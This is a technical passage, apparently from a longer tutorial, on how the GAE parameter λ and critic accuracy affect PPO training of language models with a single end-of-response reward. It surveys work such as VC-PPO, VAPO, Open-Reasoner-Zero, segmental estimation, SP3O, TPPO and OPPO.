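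An intermediate λ can reduce the effect of a critic's mistake enough for training to favor the better approach. In the previous section, bootstrapping from a misleading critic gave the substitution a lower weight (+0.1) than the clumsy approach (+0.2). If that critic's other predictions are right, λ = 0.5 changes the weights to +0.25 and +0.05, respectively. The mistake still distorts the weights, but training now moves the model toward the substitution.

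### Why γ and λ are different

The parameters γ and λ occur in the closed form only as a product, and both reduce the influence of later events. But γ also appears inside each TD error, where it changes what the critic should predict. With γ below 1, the critic should predict the expected *discounted* reward, and an action is judged by its effect on that.

In the example with γ = 0.9, the true discounted advantage of the substitution is $0.9^2\times0.4=0.324$, because the reward arrives two actions later, while the final calculation's is still 0.2. Even a perfect critic and unlimited data would reproduce these numbers, which undervalue the substitution. With γ = 1, λ = 0.9 and a perfect critic, the estimates for the substitution average 0.4, the correct value. Schulman and colleagues say that γ below 1 biases the gradient however accurate the critic is, while λ below 1 does so only when the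 critic is inaccurate. They attribute to this difference their experimental finding that the best λ was much lower than the best γ.

Many implementations of the discounted update also leave out a factor of $\gamma^t$ that should multiply the update at action $t$. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota, 2019) proves that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function, so there may be no quantity that it consistently improves. The paper also constructs a case in which exact updates drive the policy toward the worst possible outcome, whether measured by discounted or total reward.

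The danger shrinks as γ approaches 1. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) bounds the bias by a multiple of $1-\gamma$, and shows that slowly raising γ as the learning rate falls recovers the standard guarantees of gradient ascent on total reward. Language-model developers avoid the issue when they set γ to 1, but then only λ, of the two parameters, can reduce variance.

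### GAE as reward shaping

Another way to understand GAE is that it first moves the reward closer to the actions responsible for it, and then ignores what happens much later. The first part is a form of reward shaping, which means adding rewards to make a task easier to learn. In 1999, Ng and colleagues proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that one kind of addition is always safe. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and add the discounted change in that number to the reward:

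$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

This shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The sum of the shaped rewards from $s_t$ onward, discounted by γ, is the original return minus $\Phi(s_t)$, because the other terms cancel. This lowers the return for every action at $s_t$ by the same amount, so the actions' advantages stay the same. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, other changes to the reward can change which policy is best, apart from simple rescaling.

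If $\Phi$ is the critic's prediction, the shaped reward is the TD error. GAE then sums the shaped rewards with a steeper discount, $\gamma\lambda$ instead of $\gamma$. The shaping is harmless, but the steeper discount is safe only if the shaping has moved the reward close enough in time to the action that caused it.

Schulman and colleagues describe this with a response function, which measures how much choosing action $a_t$ changes the expected reward $l$ actions later:

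$$\chi(l;s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}[r_{t+l}\mid s_t,a_t]-\mathbb{E}[r_{t+l}\mid s_t]$$

The advantage is the discounted sum of these changes. For the substitution in step 2, the response is 0 immediately, 0 one action later, and 0.4 two actions later, when the reward arrives. Shaping with exact values moves the whole 0.4 to the substitution itself, so a steep discount then removes only noise. With the flat critic, the 0.4 stays two actions later, so λ = 0.5 reduces it to $0.5^2\times0.4=0.1$.

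As a rule of thumb, GAE ignores TD errors that come much more than $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ actions later. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, that is about 20 actions. For a language model, each action is a token, so 20 actions are roughly a sentence. The choice of λ therefore matters much more than it does for a robot that receives rewards constantly.

### Earlier versions of the formula

Sutton's 1988 paper introduced λ as part of TD(λ), a method for training predictors. When a prediction changes, TD(λ) also adjusts earlier predictions, weighting the one made $k$ steps before by $\lambda^k$. Sutton observed that other weightings might suit some applications, but exponential weighting lets a program keep a single running total and update it as each observation arrives, without storing all the earlier observations separately.

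GAE applies the same weighting to actions, and one can compute it in either direction. The recursion gives each action a fading sum of the TD errors that come after it. *GRPO-λ* (2025) writes out the equivalent backward view, in which each TD error updates all the actions before it:

$$\sum_t\hat A_t\,g_t=\sum_t\delta_t\,z_t,\qquad z_t=g_t+\gamma\lambda\,z_{t-1}$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability of action $a_t$. The running total $z_t$ is an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions that can still receive credit or blame. It is zero before the first action.

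Schulman and colleagues credit two earlier works with the formula. *An Analysis of Actor/Critic Algorithms Using Eligibility Traces* (Kimura and Kobayashi, 1998) used traces for the policy as well as the critic. In the journal version, Kimura and Kobayashi (2000) reported that traces let a policy learn fairly well even when the critic was "hopelessly inaccurate" for conventional methods, because the policy then followed actual returns. They also reported that an accurate critic made learning much faster. They demonstrated this on two simulated problems, including pole balancing.

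The other predecessor, Wawrzyński's *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning by Sequential Actor-Critics and Experience Replay* (2009), combined methods of this family with the reuse of past experience. A simulated cart learned to swing up a pole after 20 minutes of simulated time, and a simulated walking robot called Half-Cheetah learned its task in four hours. Schulman and colleagues added a more general analysis that covers both learning during an episode and learning from whole batches. They also demonstrated the methods with larger neural networks.

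### The 2015 robot experiments

Schulman and colleagues tested GAE on four simulated control problems. They updated the policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that explicitly limits how far each update can move the policy. They kept this algorithm fixed and varied γ and λ. For comparison, they trained policies without a critic, using the average return at each time step as the baseline.

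The simplest task was cart-pole, in which a cart must move back and forth to balance a pole. Each update used 20 attempts of up to 1,000 time steps. The best results after 20 updates, averaged over 21 random seeds, came from γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99.

In the harder tasks, a network with three hidden layers controlled a robot's joints, and a second network of nearly the same design served as the critic. The two-legged robot had 10 controllable joints and a state of 33 numbers. It earned reward mainly for moving forward, with small penalties for effort and hard impacts. Over nine trials, the best settings were γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. After 1,000 updates of 50,000 time steps each, or 5.8 days of simulated experience, the robot ran with a fast and stable gait.

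The remaining two tasks required more computation, so the team ran only five trials for each setting and fixed γ at 0.995. For a four-legged robot learning to walk, a critic with λ = 0.96 worked best, ahead of λ = 0 and training without a critic. For a two-legged robot learning to stand up from lying on its back, a critic always helped, but λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 gave about the same results, so bootstrapping from the critic brought no clear gain over using it only as a baseline.

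In the experiments, λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually did best, while λ = 0 led to excessive bias and poor performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists 0.95 as a common starting point. That value comes from tasks very different from writing text. The robots received a reward every hundredth of a second, so even a short run of TD errors contained information about how well they were doing. With γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.96, the rule of thumb gives a reach of about 22 time steps, or less than a quarter of a second. That may be long enough to tell whether a robot has placed its foot well. A language model with one terminal reward gets no such feedback after 22 tokens, unless the critic's prediction has changed by then for good reason.

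## Choosing λ when the only reward comes at the end

The common setting of λ = 0.95 came to language models from simulated robots and video games. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) explain that it suited those tasks because rewards accumulate over an episode, so returns vary widely and reducing their variance is worth some bias. A single reward of 0 or 1 varies much less, however long the response. Wei and colleagues derive upper bounds on the variance of the policy gradient. These bounds grow with the cube of the episode's length when rewards accumulate, but only in proportion to the length when the total reward stays between 0 and 1.

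A low λ is also a bigger problem for long responses, because GAE gives the actual outcome a weight of $\lambda^{D-1}$ when $D$ tokens remain. At λ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 14 tokens. The table shows this weight at various distances from the last token.

| Tokens before the last | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
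| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻²²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

This decay would do no harm if the critic were exact, but many implementations use the same λ to compute the critic's training targets. At λ = 0.95, the target for a prefix 100 tokens before the last one gives 0.6% of its weight to the actual outcome and 99.4% to the critic's own later predictions. The critic can therefore be badly wrong about early prefixes and still match its targets closely.

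Information about real outcomes spreads backward over repeated rounds of training, but each target draws mainly on predictions within about the next 20 tokens. If the critic had to learn every prefix separately, the information would need roughly 500 rounds to travel 10,000 tokens. A neural network generalizes between prefixes, which can speed this up but can also spread errors.

Explained variance, a standard measure of a critic's quality, can hide the problem. It is 1 minus the variance of the critic's errors divided by the variance of its targets, so a value near 1 normally means a good fit. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi and colleagues computed it against targets with λ = 0.99. It quickly approached 1 because the critic was mostly predicting its own earlier predictions, but the policy's training remained unstable. When they trained the critic on actual outcomes and measured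 explained variance against those, the value became more realistic and training became more stable.

### How a badly initialized critic shortens responses

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance met a second problem when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics. They followed common practice, setting λ to 0.95 and initializing the critic from a reward model. Qwen's responses soon became much shorter, and its accuracy on AIME fell. The verifier checked only the final answer, so it was unlikely to favor short responses. The team therefore plotted the advantages by token position and found that they were more positive for earlier tokens.

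They traced this to the reward model, which is trained only on the score at the end of a complete response and tends to give lower scores to less complete text. A critic that starts as a copy of the reward model predicts low values early in a response and higher values later. Each additional token then seems to raise the expected reward, and GAE adds up these spurious gains.

The critic's low predictions also make continuing look worse than stopping. Suppose a model can answer at once with a 40% chance of being right, or work for another 1,000 tokens and raise the chance to 60%. If the critic predicts 0.2 for any unfinished solution, the decision to keep working gets a weight of about 0.2 minus the baseline, because predictions over the next few dozen tokens dominate the estimate. An immediate answer takes only a few tokens, so its weight depends mostly on the real outcome and averages nearly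 0.4 minus the same baseline, which leads training to favor answering at once.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes and called the result VC-PPO, for value-calibrated PPO:

- Before training the policy, they pretrained the critic on responses from a fixed policy, using the observed returns as targets. Its loss fell quickly at first, which they attribute to the critic learning the right range of values. It then fell more slowly, as the critic learned which tokens were more promising.
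- During training, they used λ = 1 for the critic's targets and kept λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages. They call this decoupled GAE.

After pretraining, response length no longer collapsed. The paper's main result is a rise in the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0, but the baseline was limited to about 8,000 tokens and the other run to about 16,000. The table compares runs at the shorter limit.

| Method | Critic's λ | Policy's λ | AIME score (%) |
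|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | no critic | no critic | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |

At the longer limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9. The amount of critic pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the AIME score was 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. The team suspects that the longest pretraining led to overfitting.

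These experiments don't cleanly separate the effects of the two changes. The paper gives no score for decoupled GAE without pretraining. Its run "without decoupled GAE" has the same AIME score, 29.4, as the run with λ = 1 for both policy and critic, which suggests that the team removed the decoupling by raising the policy's λ. If so, the run shows how much a noisier policy update lowers the score, not how much training the critic on its own predictions does.

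Yuan and colleagues conclude that a critic tolerates noise better than a policy does. A critic is trained by regression, so noisy outcomes can average out across many similar prefixes, whereas noise in the advantages directly changes what the policy learns to do.

### Can an arbitrary critic leave the gradient unbiased?

To justify decoupling, Yuan and colleagues argue that "plugging in an arbitrary value function does not introduce additional bias" to the policy gradient. Their derivation writes the GAE advantage as an average of returns over different numbers of actions, minus the critic's prediction $\hat V(s_t)$. They then drop $\hat V(s_t)$ because it doesn't depend on the next token. That step is correct, but for a single terminal reward $R$ and γ = 1 it leaves

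$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{D-1}\lambda^{k-1}\hat V(s_{t+k})+\lambda^{D-1}R$$

These later predictions can still bias the gradient. At λ = 0.95, they have 99.4% of the weight for a token 100 places before the last.

The bias is easy to see with a critic that predicts 1 for any prefix containing the word "therefore" and 0 for any other. If the model first writes "therefore" 1,000 tokens before the end, that token gets a weight of almost exactly 1, whether or not the answer is right. Most tokens the model could have written instead get less. The policy therefore learns to write the word even if it doesn't affect whether the answer is right. At λ = 1, the same critic would not bias the policy gradient.

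The claim therefore holds for the subtracted baseline, but it holds for the whole estimate only when λ is 1 or the critic has no harmful errors. Decoupling can still reduce bias, because bias depends on the critic's accuracy rather than the λ used to train it, and a critic trained on real outcomes is likely to be more accurate far from the end.

### Adapting λ to the length of the response

A fixed λ looks about the same number of tokens ahead in a 200-token response as in a 20,000-token one. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), also from ByteDance, instead makes the reach proportional to the length of the response. Setting the rule of thumb for that reach, $1/(1-\lambda)$, equal to a fraction or multiple $\alpha$ of the length $l$ gives

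$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}=\alpha l \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The ByteDance team used α = 0.05. A 1,000-token response then gets λ = 0.98, with a reach of about 50 tokens, and a 10,000-token response gets λ = 0.998, with a reach of about 500. (The formula needs a response longer than $1/\alpha$ tokens. For shorter episodes, Wei and colleagues set λ to zero in their simulated control tasks.)

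The outcome has its smallest weight at the first token, where

$$\lambda^{l-1}=\left(1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}\right)^{l-1}\approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

Length has almost no effect on this minimum. When a fraction $f$ of the response remains, the weight is about $e^{-f/\alpha}$, as Wei and colleagues show. With α = 0.05, the minimum is only $e^{-20}$, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The weight is still only 0.00005 halfway through the response, and it reaches 0.37 when 5% remains. The critic's predictions therefore determine nearly all the credit for early tokens, as they do at λ = 0.95, but that credit now draws on predictions across hundreds of tokens, and more of the final part of the response gets its credit from the actual outcome.

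VAPO scored about 60 on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B, while ordinary PPO scored 5. The paper gives 47 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero method on the same base model and 50 for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. Three repeated runs all peaked between 60 and 61. The team then removed each of its seven changes in turn:

| Change removed | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Critic pretraining | 11 |
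| Separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| Length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| Higher upper limit for clipping | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the loss | 53 |
| Extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Several responses per prompt | 55 |

This tests the effect of pretraining, which the earlier paper did not do. Without pretraining, training collapsed much as it did with ordinary PPO. The drops add up to 123 points, more than twice the total improvement of 55, so the changes depend on one another and no single drop measures how much a change would help by itself. For example, the 15-point drop from removing length-adaptive λ was measured in a system that already had a pretrained critic with its own λ.

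### The simpler choice of λ = 1

Two weeks before the VAPO paper appeared, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, reported good results without any bootstrapping. They set γ and λ to 1, normalized the advantages across the batch, and trained the critic directly on outcomes. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and they used no penalty for drifting from a reference model.

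Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model started from the same base model as DeepSeek's R1-Zero-Qwen-32B and outperformed it on AIME 2024, MATH500 (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) with a tenth of the training steps. But the number of steps doesn't measure total compute, and their steps were large, with 64 responses to each of 128 prompts. Averaging over 8,192 responses makes the extra noise from λ = 1 easier to tolerate.

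Other experiments from this period also favored λ = 1 over 0.95. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two settings on competition mathematics, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but nearly as well at λ = 1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, reports that PPO with γ = λ = 1 significantly outperformed GRPO in a project called Logic-RL.

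Some evidence favors λ below 1. In the VC-PPO experiments, using λ = 1 for the policy scored 12.5 points lower than using λ = 0.99. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports stable PPO training with λ below 1 on eight problems, but unstable training with λ = 1 on four, where responses also took many more steps to shorten. Its two runs used problems from different collections, and results from so few problems are weak evidence about large-scale training.

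Clipping and data reuse can also matter as much as λ. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly full reward. PPO's reward collapsed even at λ = 1. Training became stable when they limited the change in each token's probability instead of the ratio between its new and old probabilities. Their runs made four updates per batch. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* made only one policy update per batch, so PPO's clipping had almost no effect, which may be why ordinary PPO remained stable there.

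### Bootstrapping only at segment boundaries

Between the extremes of relying on the critic at every token and not relying on it at all, one can use its predictions at a few chosen points. Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, divide a response into segments and apply λ only where a new segment begins:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda_t\,\hat A_{t+1},\qquad \lambda_t=\begin{cases}\lambda & \text{if the next token starts a segment}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

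A segment starts at any token to which the model gave a probability below 0.2. Low probability is meant to mark a turn to a new idea, since a model can easily predict how to finish a phrase or a routine calculation. Within a segment the TD errors telescope, so the critic's predictions there cancel out. The outcome's weight depends on the number of boundaries ahead instead of the number of tokens. With λ = 0.95, the outcome still gets only 0.6% of the weight at a token followed by 100 boundaries, but those boundaries might span several thousand tokens.

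The team trained Qwen3-8B on 17,000 mathematics problems with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The average score on four sets of competition problems was 40.98% with segments, 38.76% with λ = 1 and 38.89% with length-adaptive λ at α = 0.2. The last two differ by only 0.13 points, so this experiment gives little reason to choose between them. Segments also scored higher than λ = 1 with models of 4 and 14 billion parameters, and on code and science problems.

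Gong and colleagues checked the advantages themselves by sampling 32 continuations each from the start and end of selected stretches of text and using the change in success rate as a reference. The segment-based advantages correlated with this reference more closely than ordinary GAE did at any λ they tried. The reference is rough because each success rate has a standard error of up to about 0.09, and every token in a stretch is assigned the same advantage.

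Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They assume segments of equal length $M$ and a critic whose errors can grow by a factor of $e$ for every $\beta$ tokens of distance from the end. The resulting bound on the bias of the first token's advantage is proportional to

$$1+\frac{1-\lambda}{e^{M/\beta}-\lambda}$$

The 1 comes from the baseline, which doesn't bias the gradient. The fraction comes from later predictions and shrinks as segments get longer. With λ = 0.95 and β = 1,000, it falls from 0.98 for single tokens to 0.32 for 100-token segments. Yet in preliminary experiments, segments of equal length did not make training more efficient. The benefit apparently depends on where the segment boundaries fall, not only on using fewer predictions.

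### Settings in use in 2026

Recent work largely agrees that the critic should be trained on actual outcomes, with λ = 1. For the policy, developers have moved toward much less bootstrapping than in the original VAPO setting. The table shows what each choice means for a response of 1,000 or 10,000 tokens.

| Work | Policy setting | λ at 1,000 tokens | λ at 10,000 tokens | Smallest weight on the outcome |
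|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VAPO* | α = 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Gong and colleagues, comparison run | α = 0.2 | 0.995 | 0.9995 | 0.007 |
| *Best Practice Critic Optimization* | α = 0.4 | 0.9975 | 0.99975 | 0.08 |
| Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* | α = 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.99993 | 0.51 |
| Hu and colleagues | λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

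Hou and colleagues trained agents on tasks of up to 128,000 tokens. At that length, α = 1.5 gives a λ of about 0.999995. Developers used the method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. This shows that light bootstrapping works at a large scale, but the paper doesn't compare 1.5 with other values of α, so it may not be the best choice.

Qi and colleagues compared settings of λ on their set of 1,460 solvable problems. A fixed λ of 0.99 reached high reward fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025, which was not in the training data, declined after an early peak. With λ = 1, accuracy did not decline in this way, but learning was slower. Length-adaptive λ with α = 0.4 learned faster than λ = 1 and limited the overfitting. They had already restricted the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards before this comparison. An unrestricted critic sometimes predicted success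 probabilities below 0 or above 1, and when λ is below 1, such errors directly affect the policy's update.

Venkatraman and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons missed the useful range of λ. In a response of 8,192 tokens, even λ = 0.99 gives the outcome a weight of only about 10⁻³⁶ in the first token's advantage estimate, so a comparison of 0.95, 0.99 and 1 tests nothing between relying almost entirely on the critic and not relying on it at all. They chose λ = 0.999888 to make that weight 40%. On a mixture of reasoning puzzles, training with this value earned significantly more reward than training with λ = 1, averaged over two runs of each. They still used λ = 1 in their main experiments, to keep the gradient unbiased.

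The advantage of a λ just below 1 may not carry over to every task. In simulated control tasks with one reward at the end, Wei and colleagues found that λ = 1 and a length-adaptive λ with α = 1.5 gave scores within 0.004 of each other, on a scale from 0 to 1, at every batch size. Heavier bootstrapping helped mainly with small batches. For a new task, λ = 1 is the safer starting point because critic errors then can't bias the policy gradient. Once the critic predicts real outcomes well, a length-adaptive λ with α between about 0.4 and 1.5 is worth testing against λ = 1.

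## How well critics track progress within a response

Whether a λ below 1 is worth using depends on how accurate the critic is. Measuring the critic's accuracy is simple but takes a lot of compute. One samples many continuations of a prefix from the current policy, and the share that end in a correct answer estimates the prefix's true value.

*VinePPO* applied this test to DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model, during PPO training on competition mathematics. The team sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step, so the standard error of each reference value was at most about 0.03. They counted a prediction as correct if it came within 0.05 of the reference. The critic's accuracy rose during training, but only to 65%. The critic sometimes predicted high values for prefixes that almost never led to a correct answer and low values for prefixes that nearly always did.

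VinePPO replaces the critic with estimates from fresh continuations. With only nine continuations, these estimates were correct 70% to 90% of the time. Nine continuations can't produce an estimate within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. The high accuracy therefore suggests that most prefixes had values near 0 or 1. The critic often gave inaccurate estimates even for these prefixes, whose outcomes were nearly certain.

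The team also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic scored the best one highest. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the critic did little better for most of training. Its errors grew toward the end of a solution. The team suspects that the critic can rely on memorization for early steps, which resemble its training data, but generalizes poorly to the more varied later steps.

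### Why explained variance looked healthy

The critics in these experiments had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which normally indicates a good fit. In the example from the previous section, this measure was misleading because the targets contained the critic's own predictions. That can't be the case here, because the team used λ = 1 and trained the critic on actual outcomes.

When all prefixes of a response have the same target, targets vary only between responses. A critic can therefore reach a high explained variance by separating good responses from bad ones, even if it misses every change in value within a response.

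Suppose a model solves half its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.95 or 0.05 from the problem alone, and keeps that prediction throughout the response, has an explained variance of 0.81, even though its predictions contain no information about individual steps. At λ = 1, it gives every token in a response the same advantage.

### Value flattening

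Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 17,000 mathematics problems. For 64 responses, they estimated the true value at intervals of 5% of the response's length by sampling 128 to 256 continuations from each prefix. These values often changed sharply between points, while the critic's predictions hardly changed or moved in the wrong direction. They call this value flattening. As training went on, the critic got better at predicting which responses would succeed, but its predictions varied less within each response.

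In FrozenLake, a simple task in which an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes, the critic's predictions also became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew. But the training configuration stayed fixed, so the need for more training on larger grids may explain part of the effect.

Li and colleagues identify two causes. The first is the squared-error loss. Let $v_t$ be the critic's prediction at prefix $t$, $\bar v$ its average over the $T$ prefixes of a response, and $R$ the outcome. Each error $v_t-R$ is the sum of $\bar v-R$ and $v_t-\bar v$. Squaring and averaging gives

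$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The cross term disappears because deviations from an average sum to zero. The first term on the right measures how well the average prediction fits the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, so for a given average, the loss is lowest when all the predictions are equal.

In the four-step algebra example, an exact critic predicts 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 before the steps of the successful solution. These predictions have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04, so their mean squared error against the final reward of 1 is $(1-0.6)^2+0.04=0.20$. A constant prediction of 0.6 would have a lower loss, 0.16, even though it misses the effect of the substitution. If the final answer had been wrong, the constant prediction would again have the lower loss, 0.36 against 0.40.

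Despite this penalty, an exact critic still has a lower expected loss overall than a flat one. *TPPO* includes the standard proof that the true value minimizes the expected squared error at each prefix. The constant 0.6 did well only because it was the average for that solution, and the text before step 2 doesn't determine which approach the model will take. Averaged over all solutions in the example, the exact critic has a loss of 0.22, while the best constant prediction, 0.4, has a loss of 0.24.

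The exact critic does better because solutions with the substitution succeed more often than those without it. But a critic can learn this only by comparing different responses, and the gain of 0.02 is small compared with the noise in individual outcomes. The decomposition therefore explains why a critic is slow to learn to track progress, but it gives no reason to expect failure with unlimited data.

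The second cause is that neighboring prefixes produce nearly identical updates. They differ by one token, so the critic's internal representation, $h_t$, is almost the same for both. The prediction is a weighted sum of the entries of $h_t$, and the gradient for those weights is $2(v_t-R)h_t$. If the predictions lie between 0 and 1, $v_t-R$ has the same sign throughout a response, and thousands of prefixes push the weights in almost the same direction. So predictions tend to rise together after a success and fall together after a failure. Li and colleagues found that the gradients became less similar as the tokens got farther apart.

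At λ = 1, a flat critic adds noise but no bias to the policy's update. When PPO reuses a batch, errors in an advantage's size or sign can also change which tokens PPO clips.

### Whether the prediction moves in the right direction

A critic could underestimate every change and still be useful if it predicted whether the chance of success rose or fell. *TPPO*, which shares several authors with the work on value flattening, tested this at five points in the PPO training of Qwen3-8B-Base. At each checkpoint, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 training problems. The team estimated the true value at nine places in each response, from 10% to 90% of its length, using 128 continuations from each place. They checked whether the critic's prediction and the estimated value moved in the same direction between neighboring places.

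The critic's prediction and the estimated chance of success moved in the same direction 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, so the critic was no better than chance and got worse with training. When the model wrongly concluded in one response that an equation had only one solution, the estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

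At λ = 1, the difference between the weights on two neighboring tokens equals the change in the critic's prediction:

$$\hat A_t-\hat A_{t+1}=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

So in that response, the text just before the mistake received a slightly higher weight than the text just after it. With accurate values, its weight would have been lower by almost 1.

### Training the critic at only a few points

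To counter value flattening, Li and colleagues propose SP3O (sparse PPO), which changes only the critic's loss in PPO. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, but the loss covers only the points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response, plus a point at 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens.

With Qwen3-8B-Base, the average score on seven sets of mathematics problems rose from 48.50% with ordinary PPO to 50.51%. GRPO scored 47.91%. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the gain was much larger, and the team also varied the training points:

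| Where the critic's loss applies | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Every token (ordinary PPO) | 37.60 |
| Three random points | 36.59 |
| 20%, 50% and 80% | 44.65 |
| 30%, 60% and 90% | 45.57 |

In a separate comparison, training the critic at three, four or eight points worked well, but using 16 or 64 gave results close to ordinary PPO. The critic's squared error in tracking changes within a response also fell, by 36% at the 30% point, 11% at the 60% point and 21% at the 90% point. SP3O trains the critic at these same points, so the figures don't show how much it improved elsewhere.

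The proposed causes don't easily explain why random points fail. Three points drawn uniformly at random are usually far apart, with the closest two separated by an eighth of the response on average, so they should also avoid redundant updates. The variance penalty covers only three predictions in both cases.

Reliably covering the end of the response may matter more. Removing the extra point at 95% lowered the average score from 45.57% to 44.10% and raised the rate of repetitive text from 1.12% to 18.33%.

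### Adding up changes in log odds

An ordinary critic predicts the value of each prefix separately. Tracking-value PPO (TPPO) instead has the critic output changes in value and adds them up. It uses log odds, $\text{logit}\,V=\log\frac{V}{1-V}$, because Bayes' rule is a simple sum on this scale.

Each token is evidence about whether the response will succeed. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of success by a likelihood ratio, which compares how often the policy chooses that token in responses that later succeed and in those that later fail. If $s'$ is the prefix after adding token $a$ to $s$, taking logarithms gives

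$$\text{logit}\,V(s')-\text{logit}\,V(s)=\log\frac{P(a\mid s,\ R=1)}{P(a\mid s,\ R=0)}$$

In the algebra example, the model uses the substitution in 40% of its successful solutions and in 1 in 15 of its failed ones, so the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds of success before step 2 are 0.4 to 0.6, or 2/3. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 4, which is the expected probability of 0.8.

The TPPO critic outputs one number $f(s_i)$ at each position and predicts

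$$\hat V(s_t)=\sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t}f(s_i)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns log odds back into a probability. The first output gives the initial estimate, and later outputs adjust it. The critic learns from the same final outcomes as in ordinary PPO, but with a cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the critic gave to the actual outcome. The gradient of this loss for the output at position $i$ is

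$$\frac1T\sum_{t=i}^{T}\left(\hat V(s_t)-R\right)$$

Each output affects all later predictions, so its training signal depends on the errors in all of them. Outputs at different positions therefore get different signals, even though they lead to the same outcome.

The Bayesian identity describes the true values and does not guarantee that the critic learns the correct likelihood ratios. Any critic's log odds can be written as a running sum, as long as its predictions lie strictly between 0 and 1. In practice, a critic that outputs each term of this sum can keep its previous estimate by outputting zero, so it doesn't have to work out the value again at every token.

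With eight responses per problem, TPPO raised the average score on seven sets of mathematics problems from 34.6% to 41.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 37.5% to 45.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base. GRPO scored 35.4% and 38.5%, respectively. With one response per problem, TPPO raised the score of Qwen3-4B from 54.0% to 64.1%. GRPO can't learn in this setting because it needs several responses to compare. On Llama 3.2 3B, TPPO beat GRPO by less than one percentage point.

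### Likelihood ratios without a critic

*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity without training a critic. A language model scores each token twice, once with the correct answer in its prompt and once without. The ratio of the two probabilities stands in for the likelihood ratio. The method sets the initial value from the success rate of eight responses to the same problem, then updates it token by token.

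Both probabilities are approximations. The identity requires the probability of a step among solutions in which the model finds the answer by itself, which can differ from its probability when the model is shown the answer. The probability without the answer covers successes as well as failures, while the identity requires failures alone. In the algebra example, the policy chooses the substitution 20% of the time overall, so even if the first approximation were perfect, the ratio would be $0.4/0.2=2$ instead of 6, and the estimated value would rise from 0.4 to only 0.57.

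OPPO uses these estimates only to set the size of each token's weight. The sign depends on whether the whole response did better or worse than the group average. Without this restriction, training on Qwen3-4B-Instruct eventually became unstable, and AIME 2024 accuracy was 43.0%, compared with 49.5% with the restriction and 46.4% for GRPO. However, the restriction means that a good step in a failed response still gets a negative weight, which OPPO can move closer to zero but can't make positive.

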